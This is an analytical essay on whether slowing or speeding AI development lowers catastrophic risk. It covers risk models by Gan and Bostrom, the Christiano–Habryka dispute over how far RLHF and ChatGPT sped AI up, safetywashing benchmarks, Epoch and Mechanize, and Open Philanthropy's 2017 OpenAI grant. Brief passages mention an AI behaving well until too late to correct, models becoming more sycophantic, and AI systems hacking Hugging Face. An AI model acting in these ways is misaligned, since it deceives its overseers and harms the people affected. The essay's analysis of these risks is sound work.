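Delay reduces AI risk only if people use the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, observes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the danger. In his model, a developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. He calibrated the model to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group considers a period of about 18 months at full speed, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at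 nearly everything. In its worked example, the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during this period is 75%.

In one of Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8% when the developer first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows its original development path up to a year late. During the safety phase, the danger halves about every three months, compared with every 20 years in the 2015 example. These results show how valuable a year would be if the group's judgments were right, but they are not evidence for those judgments.

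They also show that slowing down can raise total risk. If a developer takes longer to build each new model but does no extra safety work, each step forward is just as dangerous, and the world spends more months with dangerous models in use.

People who favour speed often say that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, so delaying AI would also delay safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, largely accept the premise but reject the conclusion. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them. Much safety research also consists of tests that warn when a system is dangerous, which are of little use if competition prevents anyone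 from stopping.

They also argue that alignment would not solve everything. Someone could use an obedient AGI to seize power, a country could start a war to stop its rival from building one, and people could gradually hand over control because each of them gains by doing so. Dealing with these dangers takes laws, treaties and public debate, which better AI can't speed up much, so the early years matter too, even if technical researchers do most of their useful work late.

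The strongest technical worry about delay is a hardware overhang, a stock of cheap, powerful computers ready for use when AI development resumes or when someone finds the right method. Progress after a pause could then be sudden, giving society no chance to adapt to intermediate systems. McAleese adds that cheap hardware lets more groups build dangerous AI, including some that can't afford a safety team. On this argument, speeding up AI development can be good because it makes progress smoother and limits it to fewer groups. But he warns that if large laboratories buy more hardware to prevent an overhang, they may make AI arrive sooner and lose the benefit. Slowing hardware progress as well would avoid the problem, if that were feasible.

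In Gan's model, hardware growth makes a delay safer. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Whether extra hardware makes a delay safer or more dangerous depends on whether someone can control how developers use it.

### Who arrives first

A year of speed-up rarely applies to everyone equally. If it goes to a careful developer or a democratic country, it may keep a worse one from winning. If it goes to the leader's rivals, it shortens the lead that the leader could have used to work on safety. The 2015 post also noted that the world was fairly stable and peaceful at the time, which might make careful development more likely than it would be later.

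The usual argument for speed is that whoever first controls AGI could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. A country might need AI many generations ahead of that of its rivals, who can steal models or sabotage data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the race between two countries as a game. If neither races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing think that each gets 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the extra danger. The incentive to race remains, since a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They accept that racing might be justified if the rival were certain to race. Their case against racing therefore depends on the claim that rivals are not certain to race and can be influenced by restraint,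 deterrence and cooperation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that fear of catastrophe will delay deployment. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player regardless of who causes it, so its size doesn't affect any player's decision about when to deploy. If this is right, a donor who slows one careful developer may have more effect on who wins than on when AI arrives.

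### The people who die during a delay

Delaying superintelligence leaves more time for some other catastrophe to occur. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also counts the people who die of disease and old age during the delay. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

His paper takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives more expected years of life when

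(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

In reality people can also wait while researchers reduce the risk. The best delay in Bostrom's basic model depends on the chance of disaster today and on how much of that risk safety work removes each year:

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
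|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and fast progress soon makes it unnecessary, so the longest delays are in between.

His formula for the best launch date can be turned into a break-even. Let *p* be the current chance of disaster, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the present death rate of 1/40 a year and *m*₁ the later rate of 1/1,400. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as

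*pr* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁

At a 20% risk, a year of delay has to lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 0.16 points in the 2015 model. The threshold is about twelve times as high because Bostrom counts ordinary deaths, while the 2015 model includes only extinction. A donor who counts future generations would set the threshold much closer to 0.16 points, because extinction would also prevent those generations from living. Bostrom acknowledges his earlier finding that when future generations count, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk, and he leaves the comparison for another paper.

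Some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are sensitive to how one values future life, even if one accepts the paper's premise. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% of itself each year, the best choice in its tables is to launch immediately. If future years of life are discounted by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch immediately.

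Bostrom's most useful result for funders is that speeding up AI development can be good before AGI exists and bad just afterwards. He expects safety research to be moderately productive before AGI, very productive for some months once researchers can study the real system, and slower after that. In one scenario, AGI is five years away. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to skip the five years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years before deployment. The same pattern holds for many starting risks below 80%. At 80%, the best plan uses all five years and then pauses for 2.2 years. A grant that helps a developer reach AGI sooner and also shortens the final round of testing would have both good and bad effects.

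He doesn't conclude that governments should impose a pause at that point. A pause could push work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He prefers that the leading developer use its lead to work on safety, but says leads are now only a few months long.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to leaving future generations out of the calculation, since many living people care about them. He also doubts that most people would accept a substantial chance of dying soon in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took that gamble, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Including future generations changes the calculation, but the objection about consent would remain even if the calculation favoured launching.

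Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, a milder version of Bostrom's conclusion. But actors who care only about their own survival would accept more risk, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

### The break-even with newer estimates

The survey behind the 2015 model is now 18 years old. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post on the lack of good current forecasts, calls the survey's figures more reasonable than some later ones but too old to rely on.

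*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a 2022 tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, both below a 2008 estimate of 19%.

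Specialists put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 20%, and the chance of one caused by AI at 12%. Superforecasters put them at about 9% and 2%. Subtracting the median for AI from the median for all causes gives only a rough estimate of the other risks. The last row below combines the AI Futures Project's 75% with the specialists' figure for other risks, although losing control of AI is not the same event as a tenth of humanity dying.

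| Estimates | AI risk | Other risk | Ratio | Years | Rise in AI risk that cancels one year of speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference (extinction) | 5% | 14% | 0.36 | 85 | 3.3% of itself |
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 6.9% | 0.31 | 78 | 4.2% |
| Specialists | 12% | 8% | 1.5 | 78 | 0.9% |
| AI Futures Project, with specialists' other risk | 75% | 8% | 9.4 | 78 | 0.14% |

In the 2015 example, where 20 years of research halve AI risk, losing one of those years raises the risk by a relative 2.5%. Speeding up AI by a year then lowers total risk under the superforecasters' estimates but raises it under the specialists'. Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion hardly moved either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions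 with known answers by mid-2025, so their records don't settle the disagreement either. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released.

The last row needs a correction because earlier AI removes other dangers only if AI itself goes well. One should therefore multiply the benefit of speed-up by the chance that it does. This hardly matters when AI risk is 5%, but at 75% it cuts the benefit to a quarter and lowers the threshold from 0.14% to 0.03%. A year of speed-up would then be harmful even if the lost year of preparation would have lowered AI risk by only 0.03 percentage points. On Bostrom's premise, which counts ordinary deaths, the year of preparation would have to lower AI risk by about 0.55 points for the speed-up to be harmful.

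## How much one organization or research programme speeds AI up

A single grant is unlikely to bring advanced AI forward by a whole year, so a donor who has put a value on a one-year speed-up has to estimate what fraction of a year an organization accounts for. In one well-documented dispute, estimates range from a few days to 16 weeks.

### Estimating a speed-up

One method starts from the share of total effort that an organization adds. Let *T* be the time it spends working, *s* its share of all the effort that goes into advanced AI, and *u* the fraction of its contribution that nobody else would have supplied during that time. Let *r* be the return on extra effort, which is the percentage by which progress speeds up when total effort rises by 1%. The speed-up is then roughly

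*T* × *s* × *u* × *r*

A laboratory that supplies 1% of the world's effort for three years speeds AI up by 11 days if *u* and *r* are both 1. If other groups would have supplied half of its contribution, and *r* is also one half, the speed-up is less than three days.

All these inputs are hard to estimate. Effort includes money, computing power and talent, and one exceptional researcher may contribute more than a hundred average ones. The value of *u* is low if the laboratory's staff and investors would otherwise have gone to a rival. The return *r* is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and share a limited supply of computers.

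Another method is to estimate how much earlier the industry reaches a given level of investment. Suppose that advanced AI arrives once yearly investment passes some threshold. A lasting increase in investment then brings AI forward by less time if investment is already growing faster. For example, a 5% increase brings it forward by about 26 days if investment doubles every year, and by about 44 days if investment grows by 50% a year.

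Both methods miss indirect effects. A popular product can attract money to the whole industry, push rivals into a race and persuade students to enter the field. It can also alarm the public and lead to earlier regulation. Some of the speed-up may also be temporary, if the field would later have caught up quickly anyway.

Estimates of how much each cause contributed don't have to add up to 100%. If a company would not exist without both of its founders, each founder's counterfactual effect is the company's entire effect, so the two add up to 200%. A donor who divides the credit among the contributors will understate what each one changed.

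### Work that would have happened anyway

Work that advances AI speeds it up unless another group would have done the same work equally well and at the same time. The common defence that somebody else would have done it is therefore incomplete. Suppose a technique makes AI progress 2% faster, and a group publishes it 18 months before anyone else would have. The group has brought advanced AI forward by 2% of 18 months, or about 11 days.

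Someone who discounts the harm because the work was inevitable has to discount the benefit too, although not always by the same amount. If a safety technique would have arrived two years later without a grant, the benefit of the grant is having the technique two years earlier. Those two years matter a lot if other researchers need the technique before they can begin their own work, and very little if they can't build on it until more powerful models exist.

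### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of safety research that may have sped AI up. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards the actions they liked. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to considered this impractical because human judgments are expensive. His first project was surprisingly successful. The team finished its first version for language models in 2019 and refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial products.

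Christiano expected simple versions of RLHF to run into serious problems, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action and an AI might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But he thought researchers would struggle to work on these problems, or to convince anyone that they mattered, before somebody had built the basic version. More ambitious proposals use the same components as RLHF. In debate, for example, AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and their training still depends on the judge's decisions.

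He considered the speed-up small because companies could get most of the same benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and because safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to accelerate it. He added that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly, which would have cancelled much of the value of the delay.

In a later footnote, Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top ten. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

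A few days can still matter. Suppose, for illustration, that getting AI a year earlier adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction. Four days then add about 0.011 points. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of almost 900,000 lives. The research was worth the added risk only if its safety benefits lowered the risk by more than 0.011 points. RLHF may well have achieved this small improvement, but nobody has measured it.

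One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did net harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano disagreed with both claims. He replied that the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner or in a different way, and that if his work did advance capabilities, the harm still has to be weighed against the benefit.

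### ChatGPT and the $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published his defence, disputed it in the comments. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two months earlier. Habryka argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's much less famous earlier model, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon. The only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had hired many of the same people.

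Christiano gave most of the credit to the chat format and easy public access. He thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success by training the model to imitate good conversations. In his view, people had not noticed how much language models had improved and would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

Christiano at first called the $10 billion unreasonable, but he and Habryka were using different definitions of AI investment. Habryka was counting a total of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, much of it spent inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this total could vary by half from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on which products took off. To add $10 billion, ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of the product-driven part, which seemed about right to him. Once Christiano saw how broad the total was, he was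 probably happy to accept the figure, and he converted it into time.

| Quantity | Estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | $10 billion | Habryka |
| Total AI investment in 2023 | $200–500 billion | Habryka |
| Increase in total investment | 2–5% | Christiano |
| Speed-up from that increase | 1–2 weeks, or less than 1 week if it lasts a single year | Christiano |
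| Speed-up from releasing ChatGPT, all things considered | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| Extra harm per dollar, because more of this money aims at general AI | 3–5 times | Habryka |
| Speed-up from ChatGPT, all things considered | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |

Under the first formula, a 5% increase in effort for one year is worth 18 days if *r* is 1, so Christiano's figure of less than a week implies that *r* is below about 0.4. He said the answer would depend on diminishing returns, how fast investment was already growing, and how much skilled people matter compared with money.

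Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by Habryka's factor of three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka went higher because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He also expected the new money to raise total investment rather than replace other money.

Habryka thought the two estimates were not enormously far apart, but the difference matters to a donor. If a year of speed-up adds one percentage point of risk, one week adds 0.02 points and 16 weeks add 0.31. Habryka was also worried because ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft further into the race, and he considered both less careful than the existing AI laboratories. An estimate in weeks doesn't measure this effect. Another commenter replied that very large companies often welcome regulation, because they can afford compliance costs that smaller competitors can't.

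Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high, because an extra $50 billion of investment in a year would let each of four large technology companies hire about 55,000 people, a large fraction of its existing workforce. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. If Habryka's $10 billion figure is right, a smaller total strengthens Habryka's case, because $10 billion would be 20% of those companies' spending instead of 2–5% of the whole.

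### How much of ChatGPT was due to RLHF

The weeks in the table are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be four to eight weeks, before allowing for others developing the method a little later. If RLHF accounted for a tenth of Christiano's one to four weeks, its share would be less than three days.

OpenAI had sold access to two similar models, one trained with RLHF and one without, and Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested real but modest differences. These comparisons don't cleanly isolate the effect of RLHF, however, because OpenAI had trained the second model to imitate its own answers that human reviewers rated highest, which some researchers also count as a kind of reinforcement learning.

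A few weeks later Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile and erratic answers. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and called the result "economically unviable". If he was right, RLHF was what made such a chatbot commercially viable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Habryka offered to bet that Microsoft would not fix the worst failures without RLHF.

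A third possibility, consistent with both observations, is that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but prevents many of its terrible ones. Large companies will not release a product that regularly embarrasses them, so if this is right, comparisons of average quality understate how much RLHF sped up commercial use.

Christiano found another criticism more convincing, that safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on other approaches. Most of the research that was supposed to build on RLHF didn't work well with models the size of GPT-3 and only started to work with later ones. He had expected methods like debate to work with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. This criticism is more a reason to doubt the benefit of developing RLHF than to think it did harm. He thought safety-minded people had done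 more damage by helping to train language models than by developing RLHF.

### What later investment shows

Investment in AI has grown enormously since 2023. If it would have grown that fast without ChatGPT, a 2–5% increase brought AI forward only a little, and even the estimate of one to two weeks may be too high. But if ChatGPT started the growth, the estimate of $10 billion is far too low. For example, if yearly investment is $400 billion and grows by half each year, bringing this growth forward by three months raises investment by about $43 billion a year at the start, and by more later.

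We can't tell from the totals which of these happened, because nobody knows what investors would have done without ChatGPT. The boom has lasted, whereas a passing fashion would probably have faded. This supports Christiano's view that people had underestimated the technology itself, but it also fits Habryka's view that one product can start a race that then keeps itself going.

There is better evidence on whether companies would eventually have paid for this kind of training. Palazzolo's *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data* reports that developers now pay startups to build copies of programs such as Salesforce or Excel in which AI agents can practise. Fortune (2026) put the global market for reinforcement learning at roughly $11.6 billion. Companies spend on such methods once they are profitable, so it is hard to believe that RLHF would have stayed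 undeveloped for long.

It remains uncertain how long other organizations would have taken to adopt RLHF without Christiano's influence. Habryka asked for examples of RLHF teams at organizations Christiano had not influenced. Every developer had a reason to copy the method after ChatGPT, so only teams that existed before its release are evidence of what would have happened without him.

### Testing for capabilities externalities

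RLHF is one example of a capabilities externality. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe a researcher who starts with model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Models B and C both achieve that score, but B has the same general ability as A, while C is more capable. C's extra general ability is the externality, and because it can make a system either safer or more dangerous, C's overall effect on safety is less clear than B's.

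Hendrycks and Mazeika expected training on human preferences to have this side effect, because users prefer smarter models. They suggested training on lasting values, such as friendship or knowledge, instead of on what people like in a summary or a piece of code.

In one proposed test, researchers first measure how much a method advances its safety goal, then how much it improves general performance, such as accuracy at recognizing images. The proposal's example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything a system has seen before. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but researchers have also found ways to improve detection with almost no change in accuracy.

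Hendrycks and Mazeika address the objection that safety researchers need more capable systems to study. They answer that researchers can work on plenty of neglected problems now, and that the rest of the field will supply the capabilities in time. Christiano's experience partly supports them, since much of his planned follow-up work had to wait for larger models anyway.

But their test would not have settled the dispute over RLHF. Habryka's main criticism was that RLHF made models pleasant enough to sell, which brought in money and competitors. A method could do that without changing a model's test scores, so a donor needs to combine the test with an estimate of the method's commercial value.

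A related problem is that a safety score may mostly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests, then compared it with their scores on safety benchmarks. Two popular measures of how well models satisfy human preferences, often treated as "alignment" measures, had correlations of 62% and 79% with capability. This is about as closely as the ordinary tests correlated with each other, which was 67.5% on average. A test of whether models repeat common misconceptions had a correlation of 81% with capability.

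Other benchmarks measured something separate from capability. Three tests of bias had correlations with capability between −37% and 33%. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the correlation was −67%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues found these results hard to predict and recommended that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation with capability.

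The result can also depend on how the score is calculated. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. The official score correlated at +0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the correlation fell to +0.16 when the researchers counted only how often a model correctly recognized safe behaviour. That second correlation had been +0.85 for the first nine models they examined, so a small sample can also mislead. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets a higher official score than five of the 21 models tested.

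A high correlation shows that more capable models get better scores. That would happen even if the benchmark had no effect on anyone's research, so the correlation doesn't prove that work on the benchmark speeds up AI. It is more direct evidence about the benefit of a grant. If scores rise whenever models become more capable, a donor who funds work to raise them may be paying for progress that would have happened anyway.

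### Safety work that companies would pay for

In 2026, one writer extended this reasoning to company budgets. Unsafe products damage a company's brand and invite lawsuits and regulation, so the company will spend on safety until another dollar there earns no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. If a donor pays for safety work that the company wants, the company can cut its own safety spending and use the savings to build AI faster.

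Suppose a donor gives $1 million for such safety work. The company cuts its own safety budget by $900,000 and puts $600,000 of that into capabilities. The grant has added only $100,000 to safety work. If the company spends $20 billion a year on capabilities, the extra $600,000 speeds it up by at most 16 minutes. The donor's main loss is the $900,000 that replaced the company's own safety spending. The writer also thought the speedup was minor because safety budgets are small, but noted that every company that uses published work gets the same saving.

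The argument depends on the donor's work being a close substitute for the company's, since a company that would have spent nothing on a problem has no spending to cut. The writer accepted that some safety work does more to prevent an existential catastrophe than to protect sales, and that it helps to have people inside companies who care about more than measurable results. The writer advised against funding research that a company might produce by itself within a couple of months, because a grant would bring that research forward by a couple of months at best.

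The same writer saw a second way for safety work to cancel out its own benefits. Visible accidents make companies and governments more careful, which leads to fewer accidents and then to less concern. The writer believed companies had become much more willing to spend on safety after AI systems hacked the company Hugging Face. Research that prevents small accidents may weaken the pressure to be careful, so the writer preferred to fund political advocacy, methods for verifying treaties, and alignment research useful only for much more powerful systems.

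This strategy is risky because it works only if the accidents are small, public and followed by good policy. Christiano had already rejected a similar complaint about RLHF, that it covers up problems and lets people avoid deeper solutions. He thought that without RLHF, companies would fix obvious problems with another superficial method. If he is right, withholding a safety technique produces fewer useful warnings than the writer hoped.

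### Training programmes and their graduates

Training programmes affect the speed of AI through the people they recruit. In 2026 funders and researchers argued about "capacity-building", paying for courses, fellowships and other ways to draw people into work on catastrophic risks. One critic wrote that capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as one of its results. The connection has some basis. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, their first funder.

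Habryka thought the critic was possibly but not obviously right. He argued that anyone who blames the movement for those companies should also credit it for the large number of people who now take the risks seriously. Another participant doubted that the world would have used the extra time well, since without the movement it would have faced the same dangers with less understanding of them.

This participant also thought new programmes speed AI up much less than the early ones did, because so many people and so much money have since entered the field. The first formula supports this for a typical graduate. If 20,000 people work on frontier capabilities (an illustrative figure), one more of average ability adds 0.005%, or about 26 minutes for each year of work. The three MATS graduates who reported working on capabilities would together have added a little over an hour a year.

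The average may hide the real danger, though, because just one graduate out of hundreds could speed AI up by weeks by founding a leading developer. A programme's organizers can't tell beforehand who that will be, but they can look at the jobs they send people into. Habryka proposed asking whether those jobs reward graduates for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or for helping others understand the situation accurately.

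A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers and small projects, said it wouldn't be true to claim that donating to the fund is definitely net positive. The grantmaker thought nobody can find actions with more than about a 60% or 70% chance of being good for the long-term future, but warned readers not to rely on the exact numbers. The grantmaker named capabilities research as the most obvious way a grant could do harm.

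A large portfolio can improve on these odds. Suppose a fund makes 100 independent grants of equal size, each with a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing an equal amount of harm. The chance that the grants together do more good than harm is about 97%. If they all succeed or fail together, it stays at 60%. The grantmaker thought that the grants were highly correlated and that one unexpectedly bad grant might cancel out all the good ones. The fund had not kept good records of its past harmful grants, but was working on it.

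The grantmaker also thought that people in this community had very likely caused some of the worst capabilities externalities of the past decade, mostly through introductions and new companies. Among technical safety projects, RLHF was the strongest candidate for such harm. This agrees with Christiano's view that the larger harm came from safety-minded people working directly on language models.

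### Epoch AI, FrontierMath and Mechanize

Critics have twice accused Epoch AI of helping developers. The first complaint was about FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned. OpenAI owns the problems and can see the questions and answers, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch planned to withhold so that it could test models independently. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it publicly, and got that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

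Critics said some of these mathematicians might have refused to help a developer improve its models. Even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, it could use them to check which training methods worked best. A defender answered that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself with little delay. If the benchmark saved OpenAI three months on something that contributes 1% of its progress, OpenAI would have gained about a day. Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open with its contributors and promised to tell future ones about funding and access before they take part. That promise addresses the complaint about consent but not the one about speed. OpenAI has since commissioned harder problems.

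The second complaint came in April 2025, when Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch to start Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do people's jobs. Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, according to Fortune. Others pointed out that donors worried about AI risk had paid for much of Epoch's work, and that the new company would probably build on what its founders had learned there.

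Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch, replied that its staff hold a range of views and that he had started it to gather evidence about AI and its risks. He had become more sceptical of those risks and said he had tried to be open about it. He pointed out that people who are much more worried than he is rely heavily on Epoch's data. One commenter noted that in early 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025. If an organization's views change while it is still spending earlier donations, its donors may no longer want to fund it.

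The founders of Mechanize acknowledge that they want to speed AI up. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that somebody will inevitably build AI that can replace human workers entirely, so the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) adds that earlier AI would bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. The Cosmos Institute published a rebuttal that objects to using inevitability to excuse technologies with bad effects and argues that people have steered technology before.

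Even if full automation will come anyway, a company that hastens it is responsible for both the harm and the benefit of its coming sooner. The founders need this to be true, since otherwise their work would bring no benefit to people alive today.

How much Mechanize speeds AI up depends on its competitors, and it has several. Deeptune, which builds similar training environments for jobs such as accounting and customer support, raised $43 million in March 2026 in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Fortune reported. Fleet was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of about $750 million, according to Palazzolo. If such companies would have met most of the demand without Mechanize, *u* is small, and Mechanize has less effect, good or bad, than its founders and critics expect.

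Epoch's donors are responsible for even less of the effect, because the founders might have started a similar company without working there. A donor estimating Epoch's share needs to know what the founders learned there, whom they met, and how much later they would otherwise have started the company.

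## Paying for influence inside a developer: the 2017 grant to OpenAI

A donor may give money to a developer, despite the risk of speeding it up, mainly in the hope of gaining a say in its decisions. The value of a gift that purchases influence in this way depends on what that influence changes.

Let *W* be the value of getting an important decision right instead of wrong. Let *c* be the chance that the donor's voice turns a wrong decision into a right one, minus the chance that it does the reverse. If the money and the donor's public support also do harm of size *D*, the gift is worth

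*cW* − *D*

Both *W* and *D* grow with the developer's importance. Influence over a laboratory that never builds anything powerful is worth nothing, but funding it does little harm. If the laboratory comes to lead the field, both the influence and the speed-up matter more. So a donor who correctly predicts that a developer will become important still doesn't know whether a board seat is worth buying. That depends mostly on *c*, and on whether the seat lasts until the important decisions come up.

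### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it was giving OpenAI $30 million over three years, 60 times what it had given MIRI the year before. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that devoted most of its effort to advancing AI research. Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute five years earlier, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

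Open Philanthropy expected more of the benefit to come from this partnership than from the money. It wanted to be close to a group that was trying to build transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. Relying largely on its technical advisers, it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best. Such a group could make concern about AI risk more respectable and give safety researchers a good place to work. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organization that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to pay a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect.

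OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing general support and the board seat. The natural alternative was therefore a smaller grant for safety research alone. It would have given Open Philanthropy less influence, but it would also have put less money into capabilities, unless OpenAI cut its own safety spending in response.

Open Philanthropy didn't discuss whether its money would make advanced AI arrive sooner, although one of its researchers had modelled the effects of such a speed-up in 2015. It did say that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership, and that it broadly expected continued progress in AI to be good for society. Someone who believes both has less reason to worry about a speed-up. But the 2015 model had left the matter open, so Open Philanthropy should have discussed it at least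 briefly.

Open Philanthropy wrote more openly about a different disagreement. OpenAI had initially emphasized distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risk or increase it, for example if laboratories needed to keep major breakthroughs secret. It no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI's leaders but expected that some might arise.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably made people at OpenAI more willing to listen to him. They also meant that Open Philanthropy was getting advice on which laboratories mattered from people who worked at one of them.

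Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, whether the two still agreed on the main issues, and whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or was becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help. These are sensible questions about *c*, but none is directly about *D*. Under the question about leading groups, OpenAI's progress in capabilities would even be a reason to continue.

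### The objections in 2017

Criticism came quickly. Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that if OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, its existence made an arms race more likely. DeepMind had held a comfortable lead and had time to check its work, but a close competitor would tempt both of them to skip safety steps. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also help groups that cared less about safety.

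The other possibility, which Hoffman thought more likely, was that the research did not lead towards superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from groups working on the alignment problem itself. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI and three other safety groups combined, and it took up a fair amount of Karnofsky's time for AI.

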